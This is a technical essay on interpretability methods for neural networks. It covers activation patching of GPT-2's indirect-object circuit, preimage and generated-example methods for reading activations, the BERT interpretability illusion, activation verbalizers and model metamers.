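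Sensitivity to ripeness is I(s; r)/H(s), the proportion of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. Here it is 1, because we can always tell from the response whether the apple is ripe. Sensitivity to the packaging is also 1, even though the packaging changes the response by only a hundredth as much. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce sensitivity to the packaging almost to zero but leave sensitivity to ripeness close to 1.

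Specificity to ripeness is I(s; r)/H(r), the proportion of the variation in the response that ripeness explains. Without noise it is 0.5, because the response has four equally likely values, which give it two bits of entropy, and ripeness accounts for one of those bits.

Invariance to the packaging is 1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s). It is 1 if the packaging explains none of the variation in the response that remains once we know whether the apple is ripe. In the example it is 0, since the packaging explains all of that variation. If the response depended on ripeness alone, the fraction would be 0/0. Pohl and colleagues count invariance as 1 in a similar case.

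The response is functional if later processes use its information about ripeness, for instance when the person decides whether to eat the apple. Functionality has no formula of this kind because it is a causal claim.

Their sensitivity can also be zero when every change to a feature changes the response. Suppose r is 1 when exactly one of s and n is 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing either feature always changes the response, but we can't infer anything about ripeness from the response alone, so sensitivity to ripeness is 0. If we also know the packaging, sensitivity rises to 1. Pohl and colleagues conclude that the response represents the combination of the two features. The preimage definition would lead to the same conclusion, as it did for "exactly one of c and n".

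All of these values depend on the stimuli. Researchers studying how the brain represents the number of dots in a picture use pictures in which number, dot size and spacing vary as independently as possible, to avoid confusing them as happened with ripeness and colour. Even with such pictures, researchers disagree about whether neurons in the parietal cortex represent number, because some studies found that the responses also depend on item size. Pohl and colleagues cite work in which natural sounds gave higher estimates of specificity than artificial ones, which suggests that the neurons are suited to the sounds they usually receive.

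### Responses that nothing uses

A response can be sensitive to a feature that no later process uses. Pohl and colleagues describe a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity from the brain area that represents ripeness spills over into a second area, which plays no part in the decision. The second area's response could have high Fisher information about ripeness and score well on sensitivity, specificity and invariance, but we would be wrong to use it to explain the person's choice.

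A defender of sensitivity can fairly reply that the definition covers only what a response encodes, and that whether anything uses that information is a separate question. But then measuring sensitivity can't by itself explain behaviour.

Fisher information can provide some evidence about whether the brain uses particular neurons, because it predicts the smallest change an observer could detect from their responses. Paradiso (1988), cited by Pohl and colleagues, found that the smallest differences in orientation that people could reliably detect matched those predicted from a model of the primary visual cortex. This is consistent with people using those neurons to judge orientation, but an area that received a copy of the same activity without added noise would match just as well. A mismatch can be more conclusive, because a person who detects smaller differences than an area's responses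 allow must also be getting information from elsewhere.

A better test is to change the neurons' response directly and leave the stimulus alone. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) electrically stimulated neurons in MT, part of the monkey visual cortex, that respond most to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction. Stimulating LIP, an area in the parietal cortex, changed how quickly the animals reported a direction. Pohl and colleagues take these results as evidence that the animals use MT for the direction of motion and LIP for the strength of the evidence about it.

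## Indirect objects in GPT-2 and the limits of one sentence template

Activation patching in a language model is roughly like electrically stimulating a monkey's visual cortex, except that researchers can replace any activation exactly and rerun the same sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to work out how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. Huang and colleagues later applied the preimage definition to the same components, so we can compare the two approaches.

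### The task and the 26 heads

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling the slots with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. In half of them, the opening clause mentions the subject before the indirect object, as in "When John and Mary went to the store".

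A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which typically makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, meaning a part of the model that accounts for a behaviour. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards, patching in activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes.

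| Class | Heads | Role in the example, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
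| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. With every other head's output replaced by an average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Removing the three name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over their role.

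### Separating a name from its position

The S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from copying "John". To do this, they could pass on the name itself or the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues built altered sentences to find out which:

- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" changes the name but keeps the position, since the subject is still the second of the two people mentioned.
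- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the name but reverses the position.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" swaps the name and also reverses the position.

They could vary name and position independently by combining these changes. They then ran the original sentences, replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those from the altered sentences. The table gives the logit differences, where a negative number means that the model gave "John" the higher logit.

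| Subject's name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped with the indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while swapping the name lowers it by 1.8 to 2.2. The heads therefore pass on both the position and the name, and the rest of the model relies more on the position. The two effects are roughly additive. Wang and colleagues fitted the six results with 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or swapped name. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

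### Reading the same heads with InversionView

Huang and colleagues trained InversionView's decoder on 250,000 sentences generated from templates for this task, with the names in both orders. They used cosine distance with ε = 0.1. For name mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), they took the activation at "to" in a sentence whose indirect object was Justin. Every sample in the preimage also had Justin as its indirect object, so they read the activation as encoding that name.

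This agrees with earlier evidence from the head's weights. Wang and colleagues passed names through the part of each name mover head that determines what it copies. The same name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The preimages also show differences between heads that Wang and colleagues had patched as a group. According to Huang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 8.6 encode only the position of the subject's first mention, head 7.9 also encodes the subject's name, and head 8.10 encodes the name and usually the position. What some heads encode also depends on the sentence. For example, the backup name mover 10.6 usually encodes the indirect object, sometimes both names, and occasionally only the subject.

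Huang and colleagues interpret 3 of the 26 heads differently from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had seen the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend from the second "John" to the first, and supposed that they copied the first one's position. The preimages for these two heads show the name instead. The third is the induction head 5.9, for which the preimages show almost no information.

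Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the name doesn't matter at this stage. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with a different subject in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the position had at least 88% of that effect. This is consistent with the preimages, because a head can encode a name that later heads don't use.

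The two teams' agreement on the other 23 heads is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they used very similar templates and a pattern peculiar to those templates could have misled them both.

### The same head at other words

When Huang and colleagues included every token of a sample in the comparison, not just "to", the closest match for head 9.9's Justin activation was sometimes at "gave". They consider this reasonable because the recipient can also come right after "gave", as in "gave Justin a drink". Activations at full stops were also somewhat similar, and the model may have to predict a name there to begin the next sentence.

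X is therefore a set of sentences paired with positions. If every position in X is at "to", we can't tell whether head 9.9 encodes "Justin is the indirect object" or just "Justin is a name that could come next". At the full stop after "Then, Anna and Justin went to the store", the input so far doesn't determine which of them will receive something. Any resemblance between the activation there and the one at "to" must therefore come from the name and not from its grammatical role. Comparing activations across positions favours describing 9.9 as a head that copies a likely next name, which also fits the evidence from its weights.

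### What the templates hide

When every sentence in X shares a property, the preimage can't show whether a head detects that property. Head 5.9 may be an example. Wang and colleagues found that patching this head affects the answer, yet its preimage seems to contain nearly all of X. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may detect that one of two names occurs twice, which is true of every sentence in X. Wang and colleagues' patching could reveal such a signal because it used sentences with three different names, in which no name is repeated. This could be tested by adding those sentences to X and checking whether their activations are far from the query's.

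Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they replaced heads outside the circuit with averages. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template. But those averages still preserve the template's grammar and the fact that a name should come next. Heads that supply this information can therefore be essential for completing the sentence without being among the 26.

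Properties that always vary together are harder to notice. In all 15 templates, "and" joins the two names, so "and" always follows the first name and a verb such as "went" always follows the second. The induction heads attend to the token after a name, so what both teams call position could be a copy of the word "and".

Wang and colleagues expected most of the position information to be the distance between the subject's two mentions. As support, they reported that lengthening the beginning of the sentences from which they patched the S-inhibition heads barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57. But this changed neither the order of the names nor the words after them. Huang and colleagues' samples for the induction head 5.5 are evidence against distance, at least for that head. The name recurs after 8 tokens in the query and after 13 in one sample, yet their activations are only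 0.020 apart. But in every printed sample inside the preimage, the repeated name comes first and is followed by "and". Testing "When Mary met John at the store, Mary gave a drink to" would help separate the effect of order from that of the following word.

Another such pair is "indirect object" and "name mentioned only once", which always refer to the same person in the original sentences. Wang and colleagues separated them by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model preferred the subject in 23.4% of these cases, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase. Being mentioned only once matters, but it can't be the only factor, because the model still preferred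 the indirect object about three quarters of the time.

### Choosing the altered prompt

Activation patching has the same limitation, because it can find only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that detect a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country.

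In 2023, researchers had no standard way of altering a prompt. Some replaced a word with a similar one, while others added random noise to the word's vector. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared these methods on the indirect-object task. They altered the second mention of the subject, either by adding noise or by replacing it with the indirect object's name, and then restored the original output of one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

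| Class | Detected with another name | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

These results use the probability of the correct name as the measure. Each method detected 6 of the 13 heads, but not the same 6.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In ordinary sentences, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the indirect object on average. With noise, they give it only 26%, and 21% goes to the first mention of the subject. Restoring the information from the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference back completely after a name replacement, but only about halfway after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative but recommended replacing words instead of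 adding noise whenever possible. Their results support that advice for this task, since the noisy vectors are unlike any the model received in training.

The results also depend on which words the researcher replaces. When the second "John" was altered, patching missed most of the name movers. When "Mary" and the first "John" were altered instead, patching revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda think this is because patching then traces the names themselves, and they recommend trying several alterations.

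### Circuits for other wordings

More recently, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined whether a circuit found with one set of prompts still explains the model when the wording changes. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. They scored every connection between components by its estimated effect when an altered prompt changes into the original, and kept the highest-scoring connections.

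Wu and colleagues found that their templates for subject–verb agreement formed two groups in GPT-2 small. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. They also report different circuits for different templates on the indirect-object task, both in GPT-2 small and in another small model, Pythia-160M. They argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in countless ways. But the agreement result shows that several templates can share a circuit, so the number of circuits for a task could still be limited.

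Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested more directly whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They varied the complexity, grammar or subject matter of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit found on one reproduced the model's behaviour on the other about as well as the circuit found on the other did.

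| Variant pairs | Carry over both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Indirect objects, all three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks, all three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit from one version of the indirect-object task is therefore a poor guide to other versions, at least in GPT-2 small. But a failure in one direction doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism. The circuit for three people might include everything needed for two plus extra parts, in which case only the two-person circuit would fail on the other version. Any drop larger than the estimated sampling noise counted as a failure, so some failures may be small. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them come from the indirect-object task.

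Even those seven pairs overlapped considerably. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections in each circuit. In the median pair that failed both ways, 45% of the connections in either circuit were in both, whereas two random selections of that size would share less than 3%. Wu and colleagues' two groups, by contrast, were almost entirely separate. The studies used different prompts, and Rai and colleagues averaged scores over 600 prompts before choosing connections, so we can't yet say how much circuits for different wordings usually overlap.

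Using many templates at once doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. The circuit from addition alone scored −17% on the box questions, and the one from the box questions alone scored 12% on addition. The combined circuit worked because it contained connections from both of these circuits. Similarly, we can't conclude that GPT-2 small handles all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates in the same way from the 87% that their circuit retained over them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead traces circuits for individual prompts, using 3,000 indirect-object sentences divided equally among 15 templates and both orders of the names.

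## Reading a direction from a corpus or from generated text

Many researchers run a model on a corpus, a large collection of ordinary text, instead of on templates, which hold most of a sentence fixed. They then read the passages that most strongly activate a neuron or a direction. A neuron is one of the numbers in the activation z. A direction is a vector v with as many entries as z, and its strength on an input is the dot product v·z. Each neuron corresponds to the direction with a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else.

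The inputs in a preimage have activation vectors close to the query's whole activation vector. The strongest passages for a direction only need to have a high value of v·z, and there is no query input to compare them with. In both cases, a person looks for what the inputs have in common, and the answer depends on X, which is now the corpus.

In the worked example, z = c + 0.05s + n. If n is always 0 in the corpus, the two strongest inputs have activations of 1.05 and 1.00, and both have c = 1. If c is always 0 instead, the two highest activations are the same, but both inputs have n = 1. Over all eight inputs, the two strongest have c = 1 and n = 1. Depending on the corpus, a researcher would conclude that z detects c, n, or the two together.

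### One neuron in several corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a real language model. They passed 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the last layer's activation at the marker that opens every input. Researchers often use this activation as a summary of the sentence. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

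Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several sentences in a set shared. Each set contained the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, those with the highest activations for a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how its sentences had been chosen.

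| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns seldom carried over from one corpus to another. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, after the researchers merged those with the same meaning. The number of sets was small, but the sentences that most strongly activated random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. Nobody has a reason to think that BERT uses random directions, so a coherent set of sentences is poor evidence that the model uses a direction.

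### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which corpus most sentences came from, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in two corpora usually come from different regions of activation space. They often also differ in how strongly they activate the neuron. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other, so merging the two corpora would have left only one corpus's pattern visible.

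This doesn't explain why sentences from a single corpus have anything in common. The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often come from one cluster. An annotator then describes the cluster, whether or not the direction is related to it. To support this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. The gap was smaller when annotators had seen a pattern.

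The third is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

Some directions did keep a meaning across corpora. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora. Chance would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time in one corpus and about once in 13 million in four independent corpora. The 1.9% is therefore far more than chance would produce, but a researcher with one corpus couldn't have told which trends would hold in the others.

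"Illusion" is a slightly misleading name for this, because neuron 221 does respond more to questions about songs than to other questions on Quora. The mistake is to assume that the pattern holds outside Quora. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which is good advice, but even four datasets can all lack the same kind of text.

### Generating text with a similar activation

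A generator can write inputs that no corpus contains. Huang and colleagues scaled InversionView up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by focusing on a few important attention heads. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) changed the generator to make the approach practical for larger models.

They also replaced the sharp edge of the preimage with a gradual one. The probability of sampling an input x is

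P(x; z) ∝ k(D(f(x), z)/ε)

where k is a function that falls as the distance grows. If k is 1 for distances below ε and 0 beyond, every input in the preimage is equally likely.

Their generator is a copy of GPT-2 small. They first train it on the inputs of one task, so that it learns to write similar inputs without being given an activation. They then freeze it and add control layers. At each layer and position, a control layer compares the text written so far with the activation z to compute a weight between −1 and 1. It scales a vector computed from z by this weight and adds the result to the generator's own activation. This lets z influence every word at every layer, whereas earlier generators received it only as extra tokens at the start. Separate linear layers translate activations from different sites, so one generator can be used for all of them.

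Training on exact pairs of inputs and activations would teach the generator to reproduce the original input. Luo and colleagues prevent this by adding noise, drawn to match k, to each activation. With the sharp threshold, the noise moves an activation by less than ε, so a noisy activation equal to z could have come from any input in the preimage of z. The generator therefore does best by learning to produce all of them.

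On the indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, 3.5% of the generated inputs fell outside the preimage, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. For the worst attention head, the figures were 31.7% and 60.5%. These percentages don't measure whether either generator missed part of the preimage.

Luo and colleagues score a property by how often the generated inputs share it with the query, averaged over many queries. One strange sample would rule out a property if every input in the preimage had to have it, but here it only lowers the score. The score needs a baseline because chance agreement differs between properties. Two random sentences have the same indirect object about 1% of the time if there are 100 equally common names, and they agree on a balanced yes-or-no property half the time.

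The five heads with the highest scores for the indirect object's name were the three name movers and two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Luo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that demonstrated a translation task with examples. The attention outputs in layers 13 to 15 encoded the task but hardly anything about the word to translate. Information about that word appeared from layer 16 onwards. They think this is why other researchers could transfer a task between prompts only by copying activations from a narrow range of layers.

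In all these experiments, X was the set of inputs for one task, and the method worked reliably only on inputs a few tens of tokens long. The 2026 conference version of *InverseScope* extends the method to models with up to 14 billion parameters and claims that it generalises to inputs unlike its training data. Running the model on the generated text is a useful check on this claim, because a generator that fails on an unfamiliar activation will produce text whose activation is far from the one it was given.

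### Rewarding a model for matching a direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a generator directly on how well its text matches. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives a direction v as an extra vector added to its activation at a placeholder token. The score of a text x is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, f_t(x))

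where f_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t in layer 42. The text therefore needs only one token whose activation points in nearly the same direction as v.

Training has two stages, and neither requires anyone to label what a direction means. The generator first learns from 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with a higher reward more likely, where the reward is the score over the last 16 tokens.

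For evaluation, the researchers used a centred cosine, which subtracts the average activation from both vectors before comparing them. This removes the large part that all activations share, like the added 10 in the earlier example. They took activations from web text the generator hadn't seen and compared its output with the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

| Text | Main test (486 activations) | Fluency test (400 activations) |
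|---|---|---|
| Best match in the corpus | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| One generated text | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Best of 64 generated texts | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Each doubling of the corpus raised its result by about 0.025. At that rate, the corpus would need nearly 2 billion tokens to match a single generated text, though De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't extrapolate that far.

Even a cosine of 0.87 is not especially close. Huang and colleagues required at least 0.9 in GPT-2, which would exclude many of these texts from the preimage. The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, though, because removing the shared part usually makes the remaining vectors less similar.

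The generator had trained only on English web text, so the researchers also tested it on 21 other sources, including other languages, code and mathematics. It beat a search of the source's own corpus in 12 cases and lost in 7, and 2 were too close to call. For activations from Thai text, the generator reached 0.74, compared with 0.42 for a search of an English corpus and 0.79 for a search of a Thai corpus of the same size. The success of a corpus search therefore depends heavily on whether the corpus contains the right kind of text.

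### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Random directions can look meaningful, so researchers want a principled way to choose which ones to interpret. A common method is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each activation z from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. The autoencoder computes how active a feature is from v·z, where v is the feature's direction, and the feature fires when the result exceeds a threshold.

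De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM on 512 features from an autoencoder with 131,072 features, about 64 of which fire for each activation. With eight texts per feature, the generator made 89% of the features fire. For about 30% of them, its best text activated the feature more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token corpus.

But 6.5% of the features never fired in 64 attempts. The generator failed more often on rare features and on those that depend on a token's position. With eight texts, it failed on 29% of features for lists and tables but on 0.1% of features for topics. Inputs that activate the difficult features exist, because a language model shown examples from the corpus could write new ones. The researchers suggest that the direction alone doesn't determine the context in which such a feature fires. If so, we learn little about the feature when we find no matching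 text.

### Strong examples and narrow descriptions

Generated texts activate many features strongly, but they led to worse feature descriptions than corpus text did. In this test, one language model read texts that activate a feature and wrote a description, and another used the description to predict which new corpus passages would activate the feature. Descriptions based on generated text correctly identified 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus text. The descriptions based on generated text were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, so they were accurate but too narrow.

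The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature fires whenever z = c + 0.05s + n exceeds 0.5. Six of the eight inputs make it fire. A generator rewarded only for activation strength would learn to produce only (1,1,1), the input with the highest activation (2.05). The description would then be "c, s and n are all 1", which correctly excludes the two inputs that don't activate the feature but also excludes five of the six that do.

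De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame a lack of variety in MAEM's texts. The estimated number of effectively distinct texts in a group of eight was 2.2 for MAEM and 2.9 for the corpus. Nothing in MAEM's reward encourages it to cover the different kinds of text that activate a feature.

Choosing the most varied of the generated texts did not close the gap, so lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, unless all 64 texts for a feature were too alike for selection to help. The test also favours corpus examples, because the passages to be classified come from ordinary text too, where a feature often fires less strongly than in text written to maximise its activation.

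If the texts in a preimage vary too little, the activation seems to encode more than it does. In one of the researchers' examples, the query was a news story about how "milk from different mothers" varies. The four best generated texts, with centred cosines of 0.87 or 0.88, were all about bacteria in women's guts. Someone who read only these would conclude that the activation encodes gut bacteria, but the query isn't about gut bacteria. Including the query among the examples corrects the mistake. A feature has no query, so a similar mistake about a feature could go unnoticed.

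Narrow examples are less of a problem when the reader needs only a rough topic. In another experiment, the directions were steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A language model read eight texts for each of 334 vectors and chose the concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly 96% of the time with generated text and 61% with corpus text. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the language model based its choice on the politics. BERT's annotators could have made the same error, since people also tend to notice the subject of a text before its form.

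### Is fluent text a valid input?

A generator that can write anything might produce strings that match a direction but that nobody would type. To rule this out, De Schamphelaere and colleagues checked whether the generated texts were fluent. Gemma-4-31B, an independent language model, assigned them a slightly higher probability per token than the passages the activations came from. Claude Sonnet 5 rated them at least as coherent as those passages in 67% of comparisons.

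Fluency is a sensible requirement to some extent, because Qwen learned from text that people wrote, and its response to a random string may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary language. The researchers also tried changing tokens one at a time to increase the uncentred cosine. This produced strings about as improbable as random tokens, with an average centred cosine of only 0.39. Other gibberish might still come closer, because the search was limited and didn't target the centred cosine.

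However, a language model also processes typing errors, tables, code and prompts written to get round its refusals. If we accept only fluent text, we can't learn how an activation responds to these inputs. Ordinary web text isn't always fluent either. One source passage contains the sentence "Context is extraordinarily necessary in any such project", and in a generated match, context is "tremendous-essential". The generated text is clumsy in the same way as its source. A strict fluency test would reject both, although the activation may partly encode this style.

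High-probability text can also lack variety. A generator that always wrote the same common sentence would score well on fluency but reveal almost nothing about the preimage. Fluent text can also be in the wrong language. For activations from Greek text, a classifier recognised only 36% of the best generated texts as Greek, compared with 84% of the best corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues can't tell whether the classifier failed on short texts or whether text in another language really produced those activations. If the second explanation is right, the generated texts would be evidence that the activations depend only weakly on language.

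Requiring fluency is therefore a choice of X. *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) makes a related point about searches that start from an activation and look for a matching input. Many inputs may match, and the result depends on the search's starting point and on the assumptions it uses about which inputs are plausible. Shu instead traces the activation back through the particular computation that produced it, using the original input. This avoids choosing among matching inputs, but it gives only one estimate per query, so it can't identify the other inputs that match the activation.

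A fairer test of validity would compare the generated text with the inputs the conclusion is supposed to cover. Fluency is a rough but reasonable substitute for that comparison when the conclusion is about ordinary web pages. But requiring fluent text could exclude the most important inputs from a study of how a model responds to attempts to mislead it.

### Examples and descriptions

Some methods have a language model describe an activation in words instead of showing examples. Descriptions are quicker to read than examples, but they may reflect what the describing model learned in training rather than what the activation contains.

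*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on questions like which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a second run of a model and prompts that model to say what the activation contains. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions from the activations at every position. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

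| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The baseline did at least as well on average, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a describer has learned anything from the activations that isn't in the text. With Llama, LIT did better than the baseline on questions about athletes, but not on average.

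Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from LIT's activations. An ordinary Llama given only the reconstruction answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from memory. In a further test, the describer had learned facts that the model under study had not, and it made up answers from what it had learned.

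The preimage definition doesn't separate these cases either. If every input in a preimage is about the United States, every one is also about a country that uses the dollar, whether or not the model encodes this fact. To find out whether the activation depends on the currency, we could compare it with activations for Ecuador, which uses the dollar, and Peru, which doesn't. We would need several such pairs, because Ecuador and Peru differ in other ways too.

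*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) defines a describer that receives an activation but no question, so the wording of a question can't suggest an answer. The describer can still fill gaps from its own knowledge.

A generated example is easier to check, because anyone with the model can run it on the text and measure the activation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues see this as the main advantage of MAEM. They add that an example can illustrate a concept that a describer has no words for. But somebody still has to work out what the examples have in common, and they can make the same errors as before.

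Descriptions can also be more informative than generated examples. The researchers compared MAEM with a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They used 92 questions that depend on an entity the text doesn't mention. The entity appeared in at least one of eight descriptions for 82% of the questions, compared with 50% for eight generated examples. The descriptions were about four times as long, but the entity still appeared in them more often when they were cut to a similar length. For one question about Brazil, all eight descriptions mentioned Brazil, while seven of the eight generated examples mentioned Jamaica.

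Running the model also doesn't check every part of an example. Another question asked for the capital of the largest island nation, and seven of eight generated texts correctly named "Indonesia". But the cosine with the activation was highest at the final word, "at", and close to zero at "Indonesia". The autoencoder's descriptions named Australia or New Zealand instead, yet matched the activation about as well. The cosine therefore shows that a text ends in a similar state, but not that the activation encodes the country named in the text. Replacing "Indonesia" with another country in the generated text and rerunning the model would show how much the activation at "at" depends on the name.

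## Images and sounds that a network cannot tell apart

In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) allowed any array of pixels or sound waveform as a matching input, even if it did not look or sound natural. They altered random noise until it produced nearly the same activations in a network as a photograph or a spoken word, and then asked people what they saw or heard.

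In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same response in the eye. Two inputs are metamers for a network if they differ but produce almost the same activations at a chosen stage. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to dozens of networks and several ways of training them.

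### Turning noise into a match

To make a metamer of a photograph, Feather and colleagues choose a stage of the network and record the photograph's activations there, A. They then feed in an image of random noise, whose activations are A′, and measure

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

This is the normalised Euclidean distance that Huang and colleagues used for their small transformers. Gradient descent here adjusts the pixels instead of the network's parameters, which stay fixed. At each step, the computer works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the distance, then changes all the pixels slightly to reduce it. After 24,000 steps, the activations nearly match. The procedure for sounds is the same, with a waveform in place of the pixels.

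Later stages depend on the input only through the matched stage, so if the two images matched exactly there, they would also match at every later stage, including the network's answer. Earlier stages can still respond differently to the two images.

The search never reaches an exact match, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and produced similar activations for both. The activations had to be more similar than chance would explain on two kinds of correlation and on the signal-to-noise ratio. They estimated chance similarity from a million random pairs of natural images or sounds.

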